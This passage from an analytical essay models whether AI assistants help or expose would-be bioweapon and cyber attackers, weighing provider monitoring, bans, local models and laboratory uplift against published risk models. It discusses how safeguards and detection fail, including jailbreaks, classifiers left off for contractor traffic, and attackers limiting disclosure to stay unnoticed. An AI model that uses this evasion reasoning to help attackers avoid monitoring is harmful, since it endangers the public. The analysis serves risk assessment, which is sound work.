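| Novice, concealment only | 1.5 times | 35% | 77% |
| PhD, concealment only | 1.1 times | 7% | 52% |
| Novice, concealment and laboratory | 17 times | 94% | 98.5% |
| PhD, concealment and laboratory | 2.2 times | 54% | 86% |

Monitoring can therefore outweigh the model's advice on concealment and still fall far short of offsetting all its help to the attacker. If providers stop half of the novices who would otherwise escape, a novice's chance of operational success falls from 26% without AI to 20% with it. His chance of completing the whole attack still rises from 0.26% to 2.2%, because the model's help multiplies that chance by 17 before monitoring halves it. Nearly all of that increase comes from help with laboratory work. Even if the model gave no advice on concealment, providers would have to stop 91% of the novices who would otherwise escape to cancel out its help.

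The result depends heavily on whether the technical help is real. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models, some of them without their biological safeguards. These percentages represent about five people and four people, so the trial found no sign of help, though it could have missed a rise of several percentage points. If AI doesn't change laboratory success, the novice's break-even point is back at 35%. But the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

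Parry and colleagues also report how forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory only about doubled the forecast risk, which suggests a break-even point of 57% instead of the 80% that a fivefold increase in risk would imply. However, the forecasts include laboratory accidents. If only a third of the original 0.3% was deliberate and AI adds only deliberate outbreaks, the risk of a deliberate outbreak rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

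### Blocking, banning and stopping

A provider can also reduce how much its AI helps attackers. If safeguards kept novices' laboratory success to 2% instead of 11%, the break-even point would fall from 94% to 68%. For technical projects, this may be more realistic than catching nearly every attacker.

Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that a novice making a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company relies mainly on classifiers that block such queries as they arrive. It had given less priority to examining conversations afterwards because it had not found this "actionable enough", but its June rule on 30-day retention for businesses suggests that it now values later examination more.

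A banned attacker who can't find another model loses the advice, and his chance of escape falls from *b* back towards *a*, but not below it unless the ban frightens him into giving up. Suppose a provider stops 14% of the novices who would otherwise escape and bans another 36%, who go on without AI. The remaining half keep the advice. On average, 29% escape (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.36 × 0.26), compared with 26% if nobody had AI. Banning every attacker at once would only bring the escape rate back to 26%, so somebody has to stop some of them to bring it lower.

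### Adding local models

Now suppose that providers stop half of the novices on hosted models who would otherwise escape, while local models give slightly worse advice, so that *b* is 36% for their users. Novices on hosted models then escape 20% of the time and those on local models 36%. The average is

0.20 × *h* + 0.36 × (1 − *h*)

This equals 26% when *h* is 62.5%. AI makes novices as a group worse at staying hidden if more than 62.5% of them stay on hosted models, and better if fewer do, even though every hosted user is still worse at it.

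Local models become much harder to offset if they provide technical help. If they raise laboratory success to 8%, a novice with a local model completes the attack 2.9% of the time (0.08 × 0.36). Even if providers stopped every user of a hosted model, 91% of novices would have to use a hosted model to keep the average at 0.26%.

The assumption that local models offer nearly as much technical help is reasonable, at least for answering questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. But Active Site's trial shows that good answers don't necessarily get a novice through the laboratory work.

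### Careful and careless attackers

The calculations so far treat all novices as alike, which can reverse the answer. Suppose half are careful and half are careless. The careful ones make better use of advice and are also harder for a provider to notice.

| | Careful half | Careless half | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape without AI | 40% | 12% | 26% |
| Chance of escape with advice | 66% | 14% | 40% |
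| Chance that a provider stops a would-be escaper | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of escape with a hosted model | 53% | 3% | 28% |

The combined estimate is 28%, which means that access to hosted models helps novices slightly. Most of the people who would otherwise escape are careful, so *d* has to be weighted by how many would escape. The weighted value is 31%, just below the break-even point of 35%. Using the simple average of 50% instead gives a combined estimate of 20% (0.40 × 0.50) and the wrong conclusion that hosted models expose novices.

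Careful attackers also make up a larger share of those who escape, rising from 77% without AI to 95% with hosted models. If careful attackers do more damage than others, the harm could rise even when fewer attackers escape.

Disclosure works in the other direction, since *b* and *d* rise together as an attacker reveals more of the plan. Suppose someone who asks only general questions has a *b* of 30% and a *d* of 5%, which gives him a 28.5% chance of escape. If he shares the whole plan, *b* rises to 40% and *d* to 50%, and his chance of escape falls to 20%. An attacker who understood this would ask little, roughly as ISIS-K warned its supporters to do, and would therefore gain little from AI.

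### More people may try

The break-even formula compares one attacker's chances, but AI may also change how many people attempt an attack. If that number doubles, as Righetti assumes for people without biology PhDs, the novice's break-even point for concealment rises from 35% to 68%. With technical help included, it rises from 94% to 97%.

A chatbot's advice could increase the number of attacks even if it doesn't help attackers escape. If it left every attacker's chance of escape at 26% but made 50% more people feel confident enough to try, providers would have to stop a third of would-be attackers to keep the number of attacks the same.

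Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they attack, than about the chance that a step succeeds. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far estimates of it can differ.

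### One number for four steps

For *d* to reach even 50%, flagging, review, referral and police action must each work 84% of the time, assuming all four are equally reliable. An assessor might reasonably think that each step works somewhere between 50% and 90% of the time. That would put *d* anywhere from 6% to 66%, a range wide enough to support almost any conclusion about concealment.

The steps also fail for different reasons. Classifiers may miss a conversation, or the police may be unable to find a user overseas, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Raising any step's success rate by a tenth raises *d* by a tenth, but a step that already works 95% of the time has little room to improve. An assessor should therefore write down all four rates for attackers who would otherwise escape, even if they are guesses, because a guess that reviewers pass along 80% of real attackers is much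 easier to dispute than a *d* of 14%.

### Published models of the risk

Published risk models mostly treat safeguards as obstacles to getting help. None of the models discussed here includes a separate probability that the provider notices an attacker and the police stop him.

The closest thing to a combined estimate is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) measures the effects of an AI model and its safeguards in time. It starts with how long novices are willing to work on an attack and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend. The model speeds up their progress, but they lose some time getting around its safeguards. To measure that loss, the developer pays a team of testers to get the model to answer harmful questions and records how long it takes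 them.

Clymer and colleagues handle bans the same way. The testers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds a delay to their time. A second team measures how long the delay should be by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

Suppose a novice is willing to work for six months and would have a 1% chance of success without AI and 10% with an unprotected model. If safeguards and bans take up three of those months, his chance might fall to 4%, which cuts the model's contribution from nine percentage points to three. The safety case lists reports to the authorities among its safeguards but leaves them out of its equations, so an attacker whom the police arrest is still assigned a 4% chance of success. If *d* is added, the provider would have to stop three quarters of the attackers who would otherwise succeed to bring the chance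 back to 1%.

Leaving out arrests is sensible for a company that has to show its model is safe, because it makes the estimate more cautious. It is less suitable for someone asking whether AI exposes attackers, since it removes the main way it could. Clymer and colleagues also warn that the method works badly when a few requests are enough to do serious harm. Advice on concealment may take only one conversation, so the time lost to a ban may not matter. (Anyone who uses their equations should note a slip in the one for the risk without AI. It contains the success curve for the unprotected model, and taken literally, it would mean that no assistant could ever increase the risk.)

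Murray and colleagues' nine models of cyberattacks multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. They calculate the chance of success from the attack steps in MITRE's catalogue, and use random sampling to carry the uncertainty in the experts' estimates through to the total. In seven of the nine models, risk is higher with the AI of the time than without it. In the models, AI helps attackers most with breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Evading defences is not on that list, although it was the most common kind of help sought by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. Attackers may therefore not ask most often for the help that experts expect to be most useful. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is reasonable because they were mainly testing the method.

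The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports experts' direct estimates of the final probability. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, the strongest models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) and DNA companies had to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove 68% of the risk, slightly less than the 76% needed to return to 0.3%. Because the 0.4% combines the AI companies' measures with DNA screening, it doesn't show how much the AI companies' measures contribute.

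In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in words, as "very low but not negligible". Its August report on the separate risk that AI models themselves act harmfully splits that risk into the probability of a problem, the expected harm and the fraction of the harm left unmitigated. The last factor corresponds to 1 − *d*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The same objection applies to *b* × (1 − *d*), but decoy accounts could measure several of the steps in *d*.

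Righetti estimates the risk before any mitigation, so his model has no term for monitoring, but one is easy to add. In his AI scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 1.1%. If every attacker used a hosted model, and providers stopped half of those without biology PhDs and a tenth of those with them, the chance would fall to about 0.7%. If only half of each group used hosted models and providers stopped the same shares of those users, it would be 0.9%. Both figures are several times the 0.15% he estimates without AI. To bring the risk back to that level, providers would have to stop about 86% of the attackers who would otherwise succeed.

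The same calculation weakens the argument that monitoring would miss much of the risk. Without AI, PhDs account for three quarters of the risk in Righetti's model, and many of them would be hard to catch. With AI, they account for about a fifth, because many more novices can make a virus. If novices are easier to notice, monitoring becomes more useful as the risk grows.

### Results for the four types of attacker

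The table gives the likely direction for each type, comparing access to current AI with no AI. These are judgements, and only the first is at all secure.

| Attacker | Effect on staying hidden | Effect with technical help included |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive lone individual | Exposes him | Probably still exposes him |
| Patient lone individual with technical training | Close to zero, in either direction | Probably helps him |
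| Criminal or terrorist group | Helps groups the police can't reach; may expose others | Probably helps |
| State service | Helps slightly | Helps |

For the impulsive individual, *b* is hardly larger than *a*, so even a small *d* is enough to decide the result. He is also likely to stay on hosted models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Knife and gun attacks also need little technical help, which would otherwise count against this result. The result could still be wrong if chatbots encourage more people to attack, or if *d* is practically zero because referrals arrive too late.

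The patient individual's break-even point for concealment might be around 7%, but a careful person with a local model or an innocent-looking job could easily keep *d* below that. The technical work matters more because it offers him the larger benefit and, on a hosted model, is also the most likely to expose him.

A group gives an AI provider more chances to notice it. If each of 20 members has a 3% chance of revealing the operation to a provider, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. If local police can arrest the members, a careless request for help with a memo may end the plot. But if they are running a fraud centre or breaking into companies from a country that won't arrest them, the provider can usually do little more than ban them, so AI probably helps them on balance, because a ban leaves them no worse off than if they had never used it.

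AI helps state services more by adding labour and speed than by keeping them hidden. Arrest is unlikely for them, so *d* has to mean the loss of an operation's cover. Public exposure of one campaign may be embarrassing, but the service can usually start another. State services can also run the strongest open-weight models themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the misuse risk from the largest of these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting them takes expertise.

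### Common errors

It is a mistake to put a test score into the formula as if it were a chance of success. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of planning for biological weapons, described in its February report, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%. Entering these scores as *b* and *a* gives a break-even point of 60%. But every participant with Opus 4 made critical errors in their plan, so their chance of success may have been close to zero.

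Another mistake is to assume that a safeguard works everywhere. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a small and unusual group of users, but an outside assessor could not have known about the gap. If detection works 50% of the time where it runs and covers 80% of the traffic that attackers use, *d* can't be higher than 40%.

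Other errors are visible in the way an assessment is written:

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Using a detector's average sensitivity as *d* | The same rate appears for careful and careless attackers |
| Counting bans as attacks prevented | The evidence for *d* is a number of closed accounts |
| Crediting the provider with people whom others would have caught | The estimate of *d* comes from all the attackers a provider found |
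| Ignoring technical help | A claim that AI makes attacks less likely rests only on *a*, *b* and *d* |
| Counting technical help twice | *b* includes practical laboratory help, and laboratory success rises too |
| Ignoring local models | The only alternative to a hosted model is no AI |

The last error affects policy most directly. In the example with local models, a novice escapes 26% of the time without AI, 20% with a hosted model and 36% with a local one. The hosted model therefore lowers his chance of escape by 6 percentage points compared with no AI. If he would otherwise use a local model, it lowers his chance by 16 points, so closing the hosted service could make the public less safe. Someone deciding whether to release an open-weight model has to compare 36% with the escape rate attackers could achieve using the models already available.

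### What to measure first

The most useful quantity to measure depends on the attack. For concealment alone, it is *d* for careful attackers. Suppose a novice's *b* plausibly ranges from 28% to 45%, and *d* from 5% to 60%. With *d* fixed at 30%, the uncertainty about *b* puts his chance of escape between 20% and 32%. With *b* fixed at 36%, the uncertainty about *d* puts it between 14% and 34%, a wider range.

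The decoy accounts proposed earlier could narrow this uncertainty if the organizers report results for the careful decoys separately. If a provider referred five of 50 careful decoys to the police, its true referral rate for such accounts would probably be between about 4% and 21%. Even if the police stopped everyone referred to them, that would be below the novice's 35% break-even point. The same result wouldn't show whether the risk was above or below a PhD's 7% break-even point, because 7% is within the range.

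For an attack that needs difficult technical work, a new laboratory trial should come first. Righetti's scenario multiplies novices' laboratory success by 11, while Active Site found no increase. Varying *d* from 5% to 60% changes the result by a factor of only 2.4. Repeating the trial with current models would therefore narrow the estimate more than any study of monitoring could, especially if one group used a hosted model with its safeguards on and another used a local model without them.
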